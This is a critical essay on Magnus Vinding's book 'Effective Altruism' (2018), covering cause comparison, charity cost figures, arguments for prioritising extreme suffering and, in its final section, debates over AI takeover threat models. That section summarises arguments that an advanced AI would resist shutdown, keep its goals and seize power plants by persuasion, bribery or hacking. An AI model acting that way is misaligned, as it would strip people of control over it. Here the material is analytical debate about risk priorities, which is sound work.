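# Magnus Vinding's "Effective Altruism: How Can We Best Help Others?" (2018)

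## The book and its method for comparing causes

Magnus Vinding's *Effective Altruism* (2018) is a short book, half introduction to effective altruism and half argument about what it should aim at. The term refers both to the project of using evidence and reason to help others as much as possible and to the movement of people who pursue it. Vinding writes about the project, and says in the preface that nobody could speak for a movement whose members hold such different views. His answer to the subtitle's question, "How Can We Best Help Others?", is that our first priority should be to prevent extreme suffering for any being that can suffer, now or in the far future.

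Vinding has a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen. Before that, according to his *About* page, he studied at Roskilde University, where he moved between physics, psychology, philosophy and geology. In 2020 he co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which aims to reduce severe suffering for all sentient beings. He left in 2026 to do independent research. His later books, listed on the center's *Team* page, include *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), to which he now refers readers of *Effective Altruism* for the full moral argument.

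The paperback came out through CreateSpace, a self-publishing service. Bookwire, a trade catalogue, lists it under April 2018, and eReaderIQ, which tracks Kindle prices, gives April 6 for the electronic edition. Mandala, a catalogue at the University of Virginia, gives July 6 instead, but April is probably right for the first appearance. The Effective Altruism Foundation paid for part of the work, without necessarily endorsing the views in it. At least some people there already shared Vinding's worries about s-risks, which are risks of future suffering on an astronomical scale. David Althaus, one of the foundation staff he thanks by name, had co-written an essay on them in 2016.

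The Center for Reducing Suffering offers the book as a free download. This is the revised edition of 2022, and all quotations below come from it. In this edition, Vinding cites work from 2020 to 2022 and recommends the Center, which did not exist when the book first appeared. His passage on artificial intelligence seems older. Every work he cites there dates from 2017 or before, so even in the 2022 text he is responding to the AI debate of the mid-2010s.

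The first four of the book's ten chapters cover thinking tools, donations, careers and the long-term future, and Vinding says that people in the movement mostly agree with what he says in them. In chapter 5 he argues that nobody can help others "as much as possible" without first saying what counts as help. He then argues in chapters 6 and 7 for suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give special priority to preventing and relieving suffering. Chapter 8 criticizes the neglect of animals, and chapter 9 uses these arguments to set priorities. The last chapter recommends that altruists look after themselves through sleep, exercise and friendships, on the ground that they can't help others for long if they burn out.

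### The pond, and whether this is just utilitarianism

Vinding opens with a thought experiment from the philosopher Peter Singer. You walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, and you can wade in and save the child, but it will ruin your clothes and shoes. Nearly everyone agrees you should. The answer stays the same if other people are standing around the pond doing nothing, or if the child is a kilometer away or on the other side of the planet but no harder to save. If neither distance nor other people's inaction makes a difference, then someone who can save a stranger abroad through an aid agency, for about the price of the shoes, has the same reason to act as the person at the pond. Singer adds that even if a good part of the donation is wasted, the cost to the giver is small compared with the good the rest does.

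Singer wrote in 1997 that the cost of a CD or a night out could decide whether someone lives. Vinding concedes that saving a life seems to cost thousands of dollars, but says that the general point "still stands undisputed". Plenty of people do dispute a duty to give up several thousand dollars, and to do it again because there is always another child, which is far more demanding than a duty to give up a shirt. The higher cost doesn't undermine Vinding's own restatement, that many of us can greatly help others "without sacrificing anything of comparable value to ourselves". That claim describes an opportunity and leaves open how much anyone owes. The rest of the book doesn't need to settle that question, since its subject is how to use whatever a reader has decided to give.

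Vinding also denies that effective altruism is utilitarianism under a new name. Utilitarianism is the view that we should make the lives of all sentient beings go as well as possible in total, or keep their misery as low as possible. A utilitarian should be an effective altruist of some kind, but an effective altruist need not be a utilitarian. Someone who thinks morality consists of duties can adopt the rule "try to help others effectively with your surplus resources". Someone who thinks in terms of virtues can treat effective help as part of a good life, and a pluralist can value it alongside other things. This seems right, though it depends heavily on the word "surplus". A person who gives away a tenth of her income as well as she can, and who would never lie or harm someone to do more good, easily fits the description, but she may be less comfortable with Vinding's talk of taking "maximal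 advantage" of our chances to improve the world.

### Impartiality and the biases

Vinding calls his tools "virtues", and the first is a willingness to treat the question of how best to help others as open. He suggests that we evolved to agree with our peers and to give answers that make us look good. Most people have a favorite way to improve the world, and few have tried to find fault with it.

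The book's later arguments depend most on impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests. On this view, a being deserves concern because it is sentient, and its gender, species and position in space or time do not matter in themselves. If distance does not matter, we have as much reason to help a child dying far away as one drowning in a pond in front of us, as in Peter Singer's example. If time and species do not matter either, most of the beings who count are unborn or not human.

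Vinding suggests that impartiality follows from consistency. He compares weighing the same suffering differently depending on where it happens to saying that 2 + 2 is 4 in my head but perhaps not in yours, and he quotes the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick in support. The analogy doesn't show that impartiality follows, because consistency only forbids us to treat two cases differently when nothing relevant separates them, and it can't tell us what is relevant. A mother who puts her own child first can hold without contradiction that every parent should do the same. Sidgwick himself never found a way to refute the consistent egoist. Impartiality is better treated as a moral premise, one that most of Vinding's readers probably already hold.

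Cause neutrality is the same attitude applied to whole problems. Having spent ten years fighting poverty is no reason to rank it above other causes.

Vinding then describes six biases. Confirmation bias and overconfidence are the familiar ones. In one study he cites on overconfidence, people who reported complete certainty were right only 70 to 85 percent of the time. He discusses speciesist bias, our habit of discounting other species, more fully in chapter 8. Wishful thinking, groupthink and scope neglect matter more for how he ranks causes.

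Wishful thinking is believing what we would like to be true. Vinding's examples are the beliefs that the future will be wonderful, that most lives on Earth are good, and that the worst suffering cannot be that bad. All three count against his own conclusions. He may well be right that people hold them for bad reasons, though pessimists presumably have biases too. But bias only explains why someone holds a belief, and showing that the belief is false takes a separate argument.

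Groupthink occurs when a group hears no dissent and drifts into irrational beliefs. Vinding's remedy is to play devil's advocate against whatever your own circle believes, which is good advice for a movement with favorite causes. The advice also applies to Vinding, who names David Pearce, Simon Knutsson and Brian Tomasik as his main influences, all of whom write about reducing suffering. To his credit, he also got comments on the book from Singer, who by Vinding's account now defends a utilitarianism that counts happiness too.

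Scope neglect means that our feelings hardly respond to the number of victims. The psychologist Paul Slovic even found that empathy shrinks as a disaster grows. Vinding therefore tells his readers to count the victims, because each number represents individuals we would overlook if we relied on intuition.

### Expected value and the three questions

Expected value is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its value, summed over the possible outcomes of an action. Vinding explains it with a bet. Option A gives you a 50 percent chance of $10,000, and option B gives you a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000:

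- A: 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000
- B: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

B is the better choice if you want as much money as possible, even though it pays nothing 99 times in 100. The usual defense is that results approach the average over many plays. A hundred rounds bring in about $500,000 on average with A and $1,000,000 with B, but there is about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) that all hundred rounds of B pay nothing. For your own finances, that risk is a decent reason to take A, since the first $10,000 usually changes a life more than the last $10,000 of a million. Vinding avoids this problem by assuming that only the amount of money matters. That assumption is easier to accept for altruism than for money, because the hundredth life you save matters as much to the person living it as the first.

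But B ranks above A only if its probability is above half a percent. At 0.4 percent, B is worth $4,000 and ranks below A. The odds of a lottery are known, but nobody can tell whether a plan to change the next century has a 1 percent chance or a 0.4 percent chance, and the ranking depends on that difference. Vinding warns that such calculations are "rarely exhaustive" in good decision-making, that we often cannot put precise numbers on values or probabilities, and that other styles of thinking should often weigh more. He refers readers to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who argued against taking expected value estimates literally. Vinding does not offer a rule for when to stop trusting the calculation.

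Opportunity cost is what you give up by choosing one use of resources over the best alternative. In the bet, choosing A means giving up $10,000 in expectation from B to get $5,000. The career chapter largely applies this idea to jobs. If you take a post at a charity that someone nearly as good would have filled, you add only the difference between your work and theirs. If you take a hedge-fund job instead and give away much of the salary, you might pay for several charity workers whom nobody would otherwise have hired. Vinding is still lukewarm about this for most people, because few can earn that much or would last in the work, and many charities in the movement were reporting that they lacked talent more than money.

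To compare whole problems, he uses a framework of three questions. How big is the problem (scale)? How much of it would extra resources solve (tractability)? How few people work on it already (neglectedness)? People who want to do this formally multiply the three:

good per extra dollar = (good per percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved per percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources per extra dollar)

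The last term is neglectedness. An extra million dollars doubles the spending on a problem that gets $1 million a year, and adds 1 percent to one that gets $100 million. If returns diminish, the extra money tends to achieve more on the neglected problem.

Vinding defines tractability more loosely, as how much of a problem we expect to solve "per resource we spend on it". Read literally, this definition already includes neglectedness, because the first million spent on a problem achieves more than the hundredth. Anyone who scores causes using his definitions could therefore easily count neglectedness twice. The mistake matters little, because he promises only "a rough sense" of the answer.

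Scale is harder to assess because it depends partly on values. Vinding says there is no unique measure of it. You could count the individuals affected or look at how intense the problem is, and he adds that intense suffering can have great magnitude even when few beings endure it. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight will judge the scale of problems quite differently from someone with a suffering-focused view, and the two could apply the same three criteria and reach opposite priorities.

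### What a donation buys

The tools look most solid in the donation figures. GiveWell evaluates charities that help people in poor countries. It concentrates there because poor people in rich countries are wealthy by comparison, and because it has found no anti-poverty program in a rich country that competes with its top recommendations. One of those, the Against Malaria Foundation, pays for bed nets. Vinding reports GiveWell's estimate that about $5,500 in donations prevents one death from malaria.

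Animal Charity Evaluators does similar work for charities that help animals. In 2018 it estimated that $1,000 given to the best of these charities would spare more than 4,000 animals a life on a factory farm, or about 25 cents an animal. At that rate, the money needed to prevent one malaria death would spare some 22,000 animals. Vinding reminds readers here of scope neglect, since hardly anyone can feel the difference between 1,000 animals and 4,000.

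The two numbers are not equally reliable. Researchers can compare child deaths in places with and without bed nets, but to estimate how many animals a campaign spares, they have to guess how much it changes what companies sell and what people eat. The numbers also measure different things, so a donor has to decide how bad life on a factory farm is before comparing it with a child's death. Vinding gives no error range for either figure.

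Vinding's second argument for animal charities is that more than 99.99 percent of sentient beings are not human, and almost no donations go to them. He writes that "these two facts alone" strongly suggest that we can help animals a lot with limited resources. But the two facts concern only scale and neglectedness, so the argument still depends on the shaky estimate for tractability. Most of those beings also live in the wild, as Vinding points out, so the percentage gives a donor little information about farms.

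The GiveWell figure is based on pages that Vinding dates to 2022. The animal estimate was four years old when the revised edition appeared, and he cites it from an archived web page. The cost of nets, the number of malaria cases and the evaluators' methods all change, so neither figure can be taken as what a donor would pay in 2026. The exact amount hardly matters for the pond argument, as long as it stays in the thousands.

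Vinding gives no figures for the remaining options. The value of a gift to an evaluator such as GiveWell depends on how much it improves the evaluator's recommendations, and is lower if the evaluator is working on the wrong cause. Vinding also suggests funding research into priorities, and names the Global Priorities Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which he notes he co-founded. He admits that no easy experiment could put a figure on the value of funding them, but argues that few people do this research and that a single finding might overturn everyone's priorities. Funding it resembles option B, except that the donor has to guess the odds.

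## Why the book puts extreme suffering first

Vinding discusses values in chapter 5 because the scale of a problem depends partly on them. He worries that people who want to help others often assume common sense will tell them what helping is. Common sense is enough when a child is drowning in a pond, but not when we ask about beings who don't exist yet. Some philosophers want the greatest possible sum of happiness minus suffering, which might mean filling the universe with happy beings. Others accept the Asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy life does not make it better. They see no loss in an empty universe and prefer it to a crowded one in which some lives are miserable. Two people could therefore both try to help others "as much as possible" and work toward opposite futures.

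A utilitarian still has to decide whether to count happiness or satisfied preferences, whether suffering counts for more, and whether enough mild pains can add up to something worse than one agony. Vinding used to give happiness and "equal" suffering the same importance, and he explains in chapters 6 and 7 why he stopped.

### Happiness nobody would miss

Jan Narveson, a philosopher who defended the Asymmetry in 1973, thought it good to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people. Christoph Fehige similarly holds that it is good to satisfy a preference somebody already has, but that we gain nothing by creating somebody with a preference and then satisfying it. The thought behind both views is that nobody is deprived if a happy person is never created, but somebody suffers if a miserable person is.

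A familiar objection is that the Asymmetry counts a miserable person's absence as an improvement, even though someone who never exists isn't around to feel relieved, either. A defender can answer that only actual problems matter, and that an uncreated happy person is not a problem for anyone. But someone who thinks happiness is good in itself won't accept that only problems matter, and most people don't seem to accept it. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people who all feel neutral, and to rate how adding one more person would change it. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, so participants thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy one worsened it.

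The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because the absence of suffering is good, while the absence of happiness is not bad for someone who never exists. Taken strictly, this argument implies that a blissful life with one toothache is worse than no life at all, and many people will conclude that one of its premises is wrong. Vinding makes more use of Benatar's other claim, that the worst pains are far worse than the best pleasures are good.

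Karl Popper argued that suffering is more urgent because it makes "a direct moral appeal" for help, while we feel no similar call to cheer up a man who is doing well. Vinding adds that we rush an ambulance to someone in agony, but would feel no hurry to hand out pills that lift contented people to ecstasy. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), offers a different explanation. The person in agony is also much worse off than the contented people, so we can't tell whether we are responding to her suffering or to how badly off she is. As a test, Ord suggests a choice between sparing a very lucky, happy person some minor pain and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. If you would help the wretched person, or even hesitate, you care at least partly about who is worst off. This test works well against anyone who puts all relief of suffering ahead of all happiness,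 but less well against Vinding, who is concerned with agony, because hardly anyone would hesitate if the lucky person's pain were torture.

Tranquilism would explain why creating happiness is never urgent. Lukas Gloor, who defends it, holds that the value of happiness lies in the absence of suffering, so untroubled contentment is no worse than bliss. On this view, visiting a friend we have missed rids us of a craving rather than taking us from a neutral state to a good one. Gloor points out that we usually have many discomforts, such as tight shoes, hunger, worries and boredom, and thinks pleasure feels good because it crowds them out for a while. Vinding defends the view by arguing that if someone is perfectly content and wants nothing more, we are in no position to tell her that her state is lacking.

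She may well be right that she lacks nothing, but it doesn't follow that nothing could make her better off. A joke can delight someone who had no craving for one, and a tranquilist has to assume that it removed some discomfort they hadn't noticed. Ord imagines a utopia of love and excitement that is about to shrink to mild pleasures, muzak and potatoes. Someone who gives happiness no weight has no reason to prevent this. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Vinding answers that words like "threat" and "losing" make us imagine disappointed people, and that we should picture creating one world or the other from nothing. That is fair, and it makes the quiet world look less like a disaster. But many people would still create the joyful world, and a tranquilist has to treat their choice as arbitrary.

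Vinding's last cases concern happiness made possible by someone else's suffering. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child, whom the citizens keep locked in a basement. Vinding asks whether we would bring such a city into existence, and he answers no. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, thinks readers recoil for another reason. The citizens wrong the child, and those who leave don't want to be accomplices. Leaving does nothing for the child, so it makes little sense as an attempt to improve the outcome. Mogensen then imagines the child in a far-off country, where her misery no longer supports the city but rescuing her would require destroying the city's happiness. In this version, Mogensen no longer feels that the city should give up its happiness.

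Vinding partly answers the suggestion that we object only to using a victim. If that were so, torturing one person to spare many others a worse torture should seem as wrong as torturing one person to entertain a crowd. He finds the torture that spares others plausibly right. The comparison suggests that preventing worse suffering can justify torture even if entertainment can't. But people may simply find it contemptible to enjoy someone's torture, and that reaction is little evidence about whether ordinary happiness could ever outweigh the victim's suffering.

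### One day of torture for ten years of bliss

Suppose you could have ten years of the greatest happiness possible, at the price of some time under torture. How much torture would you accept? Vinding expects many people to refuse outright, and thinks that those who would accept a whole day are among the most willing. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so even they would be trading at a rate of

1 day of torture : 3,650 days of bliss, or about 0.03 percent to 99.97 percent.

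Vinding infers that the worst suffering outweighs the greatest happiness by orders of magnitude, and that preventing suffering should be our main priority "on any plausible moral calculus".

As evidence of what people would accept, Vinding cites Reducing Suffering's *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare*, which Brian Tomasik ran in November 2015 on an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It has 99 usable answers. Tomasik asked how many extra years of happy, youthful life a genie would have to offer for people to accept one minute in flames, and almost half the respondents said that no number would be enough. Tomasik lists several flaws in the question. He didn't specify that the genie was honest or that the burns would heal, and one option ran to a trillion trillion trillion years, which may have skewed people's sense of a normal answer. Some people may also not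 want extra years, however happy.

Other questions produce very different rates. Caviola and colleagues described a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as if they were falling in love and the rest as if someone were torturing them. They asked what share would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world. The average answer was about 75 percent, or three happy people for each tortured one. In another experiment, the researchers made both experiences mild and stipulated that they were equally intense, and the answer fell to about 61 percent. People therefore seem to give suffering only a little more weight than equally intense happiness. But it is easier to accept the torture of 250 imaginary strangers than to volunteer for it, so these lower rates aren't obviously more accurate.

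Even if 3,650 to 1 were the right rate, Vinding's conclusion wouldn't follow directly. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally can accept the rate and say that a day of torture is 3,650 times as intense as a day of bliss. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, agrees that severe pains tend to be more intense than severe pleasures in evolved animals, but sees no deep reason for this to hold for every possible mind. He gives priority to suffering on moral grounds instead. If he is right about other minds, a rate measured on humans may be a poor guide to the far future.

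The rate also leaves out how much each outcome costs. If the money that prevents one day of torture could instead buy 10,000 days of bliss, a person who trades at 3,650 to 1 should buy the bliss. Nobody knows how to do that, and relieving agony is probably the better use of money today, but this could change as our options do. Anyone who accepts the day of torture also agrees that enough happiness can make up for it, which Vinding denies in the next chapter.

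### The principle of sympathy for intense suffering

Vinding's principle of sympathy for intense suffering concerns moments in which someone suffers so intensely that they

1. find the suffering unbearable, meaning that no effort of will could bring them to accept it, and
2. judge it "unoutweighable by any positive good", though the judgment need last only an instant.

We should minimize the amount of such moments, and this comes before anything else.

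Vinding starts from the ordinary idea that if someone thinks a pain is worth going through for the sake of a pleasure, then it is. But a person in agony may judge that nothing could make it worthwhile, while a person in ecstasy judges that her joy could make up for any agony. Vinding doubts that such ecstasy exists, but if it does, the two judgments contradict each other, and the ordinary idea can't settle which to accept. He chooses to side with whoever is worst off.

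Many sufferers can't judge whether their suffering could be outweighed. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, an earlier version of the chapter that he keeps on his website, Vinding treats an animal's suffering as unoutweighable if it is as intense as suffering that people judge unoutweighable. This is sensible, but the principle's appeal was that it relied on the sufferer's own judgment, and an observer has to guess that judgment for nearly all the beings Vinding cares about.

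Vinding's everyday illustration is a roller coaster. One child would love the ride and another would find it very unpleasant. Either both ride or neither does, and if neither does, both are perfectly fine. Most of us would skip the ride, and Vinding thinks many would still skip it if there were many eager children and only one unwilling one. If we won't impose an unpleasant ride for the sake of pleasure, he argues, we should be far less willing to impose agony. The example depends largely on the assumption that the children who miss the ride are perfectly fine. Real children are disappointed, as he concedes, and we let a town hold its festival even though somebody nearby will have a miserable night. If the example did show that no number of happy children could justify one bad ride, it would support a broader principle than the book's, which applies only to extreme suffering.

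Dax Cowart's case is much harder to dismiss. In 1973, when Cowart was 25, a gas explosion killed his father and burned two thirds of Cowart's skin. Doctors treated him against his will for 14 months, while he repeatedly asked them to let him die. He later earned a law degree, married and, by his own account, had a happy life, but he still thought they should have let him die. In his view, no happiness could compensate for what he had gone through. Vinding describes his own principle as essentially a refusal to tell Cowart, or anyone who shares Cowart's judgment, that they are wrong.

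### Whose verdict counts

Cowart is a clear case because he never changed his mind. Suppose another patient begs to die during the same treatment but ten years later is sincerely glad that the doctors continued. Vinding's condition is met as soon as she judges, even for a moment, that nothing can outweigh her suffering, so her later gratitude can't cancel it. Applying the principle here does mean telling the grateful survivor that she is wrong.

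Vinding would ask who else could have the authority to say that such suffering is outweighed. If the happy people are different people, it seems callous to let them decide that their joy makes up for a stranger's torture, and he notes that a reader may accept the principle only in such cases. Within one life, the later self has a better claim, since she remembers the agony and also knows what came after it. In a footnote to the earlier text, Vinding considers someone who ranks two kinds of extreme suffering differently depending on which she is in, and suggests trusting a later moment "with memory of both states". By the same reasoning, the grateful survivor's judgment should be considered.

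Vinding could reply that her memory has faded. He reports that he is always surprised by how bad even fairly intense suffering is, though he writes about it all the time, and compares this to an optical effect in which we can see only one of two images at once. But if happy people can't recall agony, people in agony presumably can't recall what makes life worth living, either. Certainty in the moment also doesn't settle much by itself, since we don't defer to a man in a rage who is certain that nothing matters more than revenge.

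Vinding thinks the most serious objection is that saving the person dearest to you might be worth an instance of the worst suffering. He assumes that her death would be painless and cause nobody grief, because otherwise we would only be weighing suffering against suffering. He then appeals to impartiality to argue that it shouldn't matter who suffers, so we can suppose that she does. The choice is then between keeping her alive, with agony that she herself finds nothing can outweigh, and letting her life end painlessly. Vinding finds the painless end clearly better and counts the objection as one of the best arguments for his view.

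That answer is most convincing if the agony is long. If it lasts an hour and forty good years follow, many people would choose the hour for themselves and want their friends to choose it for them. They might change their minds during the hour, but whether that should decide the matter is what is in dispute. Vinding's version also sets aside everything bad about her death except the loss of her future, and then gives that loss no weight against the hour.

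### Ord's case for symmetry

Ord's main argument for weighing happiness and suffering equally starts from the trades people make every day when they exercise, work hard to afford nicer food or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, where the units measure the effect on a person's own wellbeing. Someone who counts suffering more than twice as heavily as happiness has to call this trade wrong, although it makes everyone's life go better. Ord argues that a moral view that goes against everyone's interests in this way can't be called compassionate.

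Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's critique that much of this behavior relieves or prevents discomfort, as exercise does. He also questions whether happiness at one moment can compensate for suffering at another, even within a life. One can also hold that suffering lowers a person's wellbeing more than equally intense happiness raises it, in which case the trade was never in everyone's interest. This last reply seems right, though limited, and it answers the objection for views that merely give suffering extra weight. In any case, the bus and gym examples barely challenge the principle of sympathy, because neither involves unbearable suffering. Ord's argument applies to that principle only when people knowingly accept agony for something good, as in the example of an hour of it in exchange for forty years.

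Knutsson (2016) objects that Ord makes strong claims without citing published work that challenges them. That is a fair criticism of Ord's remark that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should minimize suffering. It doesn't affect Ord's other main argument, which is against any view that some suffering is too bad for happiness to outweigh.

In a long series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each might be only barely milder than the one before. If each is at most finitely many times worse than the next, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. With a hundred steps and a factor of two at each, it is 2^100 times worse, or about 1.3 × 10^30. So if some happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough of it can outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, one has to say that somewhere in the series a barely noticeable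 difference makes a pain incomparably worse.

Vinding objects that Ord assumes we can measure badness in ordinary numbers and add it up, which Ord's opponents deny. But the series of progressively milder pains is a problem for Vinding's view even without numbers. If enough cases of the milder pain would be worse than one case of the harsher pain at every step, and "worse than" is transitive, then enough pinpricks are worse than agony. To avoid that conclusion, Vinding must hold that at some step no number of the milder pains would be worse than one of the harsher. He says this boundary need not be sharp, and it may well be blurred, but his view still requires one.

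In the earlier text, Vinding openly accepted the consequence that a split second of suffering the sufferer judges unoutweighable is worse than any length of intense suffering she judges could still be outweighed. He softened this by pointing out that real suffering fluctuates, so anyone who suffers intensely for long will almost surely find it unbearable at some point. This makes such a case unlikely to arise, and staying well away from the boundary between the two kinds of suffering is good practical advice, but neither point explains why the boundary should matter so much.

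A better defense may come from Mogensen, who derives a similar conclusion from two claims that many people find plausible. One is that however many good lives we add to the world, adding enough slightly bad lives along with them makes things worse overall. The other is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. It follows that even a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, 1,000 slightly bad lives, then ten would be no worse than 10,000, and so on for any number. Writing ">" for "is better than", and n for a large enough number, the rest is short:

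- adding nobody > adding the good lives and n slightly bad lives
- n slightly bad lives > 1 tortured life
- so adding nobody > adding the good lives and 1 tortured life

The proof needs a few structural assumptions, for instance that any two populations can be compared and that people unaffected by a choice don't change the ranking. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, and anyone convinced by Ord's series will deny that tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Still, the proof means that anyone who holds that happiness can outweigh any suffering has to give up something that looked like common sense.

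### Whether it would be right to destroy the world

If nothing matters more than preventing extreme suffering, and such suffering is certain as long as there is life, then ending all life seems right. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces this objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own view, and to R. N. Smart, who published an English version in 1958. Vinding concedes that his principle implies it would have been better if the world had never existed, and he thinks "the fault here is to be found in the world, not the principle". But he denies that anyone should therefore try to destroy the world.

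One of his replies, which Knutsson argues in detail, is that other theories face the same objection. Suppose someone could kill everyone painlessly and replace them with slightly happier beings. A traditional utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, would have to approve, even if the new world contained more suffering, as long as it contained enough extra happiness. So the objection gives nobody a reason to prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism. It does give people a reason to reject both and hold that killing is wrong whatever the total.

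Vinding also mentions Jonathan Leighton, who wants to reduce suffering as far as possible but would "categorically refuse to intentionally destroy the planet". Mogensen leaves room for something like this, since a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what we may do to reach them. But Leighton's refusal requires a separate moral rule that outranks the prevention of suffering, which Vinding ranks above everything. Vinding himself relies on the practical answer that trying to destroy the world is not the best way to reduce suffering. That is surely true of anything a person could attempt today. But if someone had a certain and painless method, this answer would no longer apply, and only a rule like Leighton's would forbid using the method.

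## The doubts about prioritizing AI

In chapter 4, Vinding suggests that, if we are impartial about time, the main test of an action may be its expected effect on the long-term future. He assesses that future with the same three questions he applies to any other cause. Its scale is vast, since most of the sentient beings we can affect will live more than a couple of decades from now. It is also badly neglected. We evolved with little reason to think far ahead, politicians plan for the next couple of elections, companies pursue yearly profits, and non-profits have to show quick results.

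Vinding admits that tractability is the weak point. Perhaps hardly anyone works on the far future because nobody knows what to do about it, in which case the neglect doesn't suggest that gains would be easy. An action could also make the far future worse, and the huge scale would magnify the harm. Vinding wants more research into the problem, but expects it to yield "highly uncertain answers, at best of a modestly qualified kind".

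You can try to shape the far future directly, by working on a technology or institution you expect to last, or indirectly, by doing good now and relying on its effects to spread. Vinding says there is no sharp line between the two. Helping those who are worst off today might improve the values of later generations, so donating to bed net or animal charities could also be the best long-term strategy.

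It would be suspiciously convenient if the same charities were best in both the short term and the long term. Vinding responds that someone in 1800 who wanted to minimize future racism could hardly have done better than work to abolish race-based slavery. But slavery and later racism were closely connected, and we know how that history went. Preventing malaria has no such obvious link to how our descendants will treat other minds. Animal advocacy fits the example better, since concern for animals may carry over to other neglected beings. In September 2018, five months after the book, Vinding agreed in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that the best short-term and long-term actions probably differ, though he thought some actions would be good by both standards.

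### Bostrom's argument and Hanson's doubt

Vinding's example of a fairly direct effort is technical work on AI. He summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for this work in *Superintelligence*. Humans rule the Earth mainly because of our intelligence. If we build systems that pursue their programmed goals more intelligently than we can, they may take control of the world and run it according to those goals, so we had better get the goals right. People call this effort AI safety.

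The economist Robin Hanson thinks it highly unlikely that the future will depend on the design of one or even a few powerful programs. By Vinding's account, Hanson and other critics think other problems may be more urgent than AI safety, or as urgent and more neglected, though they don't call AI safety unimportant. They want us to consider what else we could do with the resources it would take. Vinding adds that even if everything depends on AI, software design may be the wrong thing to work on, because the institutions that develop and use the software could matter more. He declines to say that AI safety clearly is or isn't the most important cause.

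This is easy to agree with but gives little help to a donor with $1,000. Vinding also reports Hanson's doubt without giving Hanson's reasons. For those, he refers readers to his own *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (Vinding, 2017), which collects arguments against "foom", a sudden intelligence explosion in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The list begins with more than thirty of Hanson's essays, debates and talks. Vinding thought believers in foom had full-length books while skeptics had only essays and blog posts. He was still adding to the list in 2023, and he notes that some of the writers listed merely consider other scenarios more likely.

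### Gloor's case

Vinding gives his own reasons in the September 2018 essay, a paragraph-by-paragraph reply to Lukas Gloor. Gloor, who defends tranquilism, shares Vinding's concern for suffering, but he argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AI should come first.

Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He sees no reason to think humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, since evolution never optimized for it and a computer can be as big as a warehouse. He puts the chance that machines will surpass us this century above 15 percent, even on very conservative assumptions. If nobody can design such a machine from scratch, engineers might copy a human brain into software and run many fast copies to do AI research. Gloor thinks that once AI systems help improve AI, they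 might go from below human level to far above it in less than a year, though he also finds a slower transition plausible.

Such a system would pursue the goal it was built with, even if its designers had described it badly. Gloor's deliberately silly example is a spam filter that decides the safest way to stop spam is to take over the planet and kill everyone who might send it. Almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on, keep that goal and gather resources, eventually in space. If its machines could suffer, or if it ran simulations of evolution that included suffering animals, the total suffering could be astronomical. Gloor also thinks a superintelligence might keep its goals for millions of years, while most other achievements fade as societies change, so influencing those goals would be the most lasting thing an altruist could do.

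Gloor doesn't conclude that everyone should do technical work. His tentative proposals include promoting suffering-focused ethics, opposition to speciesism and concern for unfamiliar kinds of minds. Vinding agrees with nearly all of them. They disagree about how likely Gloor's scenario is and whether it should come before all others. Gloor revised the essay in August 2019 but kept the claims Vinding had attacked.

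### Being clever and getting things done

Vinding mainly objects that Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but then mostly writes about cognitive ability, which is much narrower. If we all woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would drive no faster and our power plants would produce no more energy. We could try to improve them, but Vinding says most of our machines and energy technology already run at 15 to 40 percent of the physical maximum, so even perfect engineering could make them only about 2.5 to 7 times as efficient. Humans also needed hands, speech and many tools to take over the world. Long-finned pilot whales have not developed advanced technology, even though they have more than twice as many neocortical neurons as we do.

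This is a good reason to doubt that better software alone would make the whole economy grow explosively. It is a weaker reason to doubt a takeover, which depends on an advantage over rivals, because a limit on the efficiency of engines applies to everybody. A system that can gain control of a power plant through persuasion, bribery or hacking also doesn't need to build a better one.

Vinding would answer that the AI's opponents will have advanced software too, and he would doubt that one program could be better at hacking than whole industries are at stopping it with specialized programs. Hanson makes the same point, and it seems to me the central disagreement. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* (2022), Vinding agrees with Hanson that growth is considerably more likely to be spread over many systems than concentrated in one or a few. He adds that anyone who hopes to influence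 the one decisive system has to guess in advance which it will be. But having many systems doesn't guarantee safety. If developers train them in similar ways, they may share the same faults, and humans could lose control to all of them together.

### Machines that already improve machines

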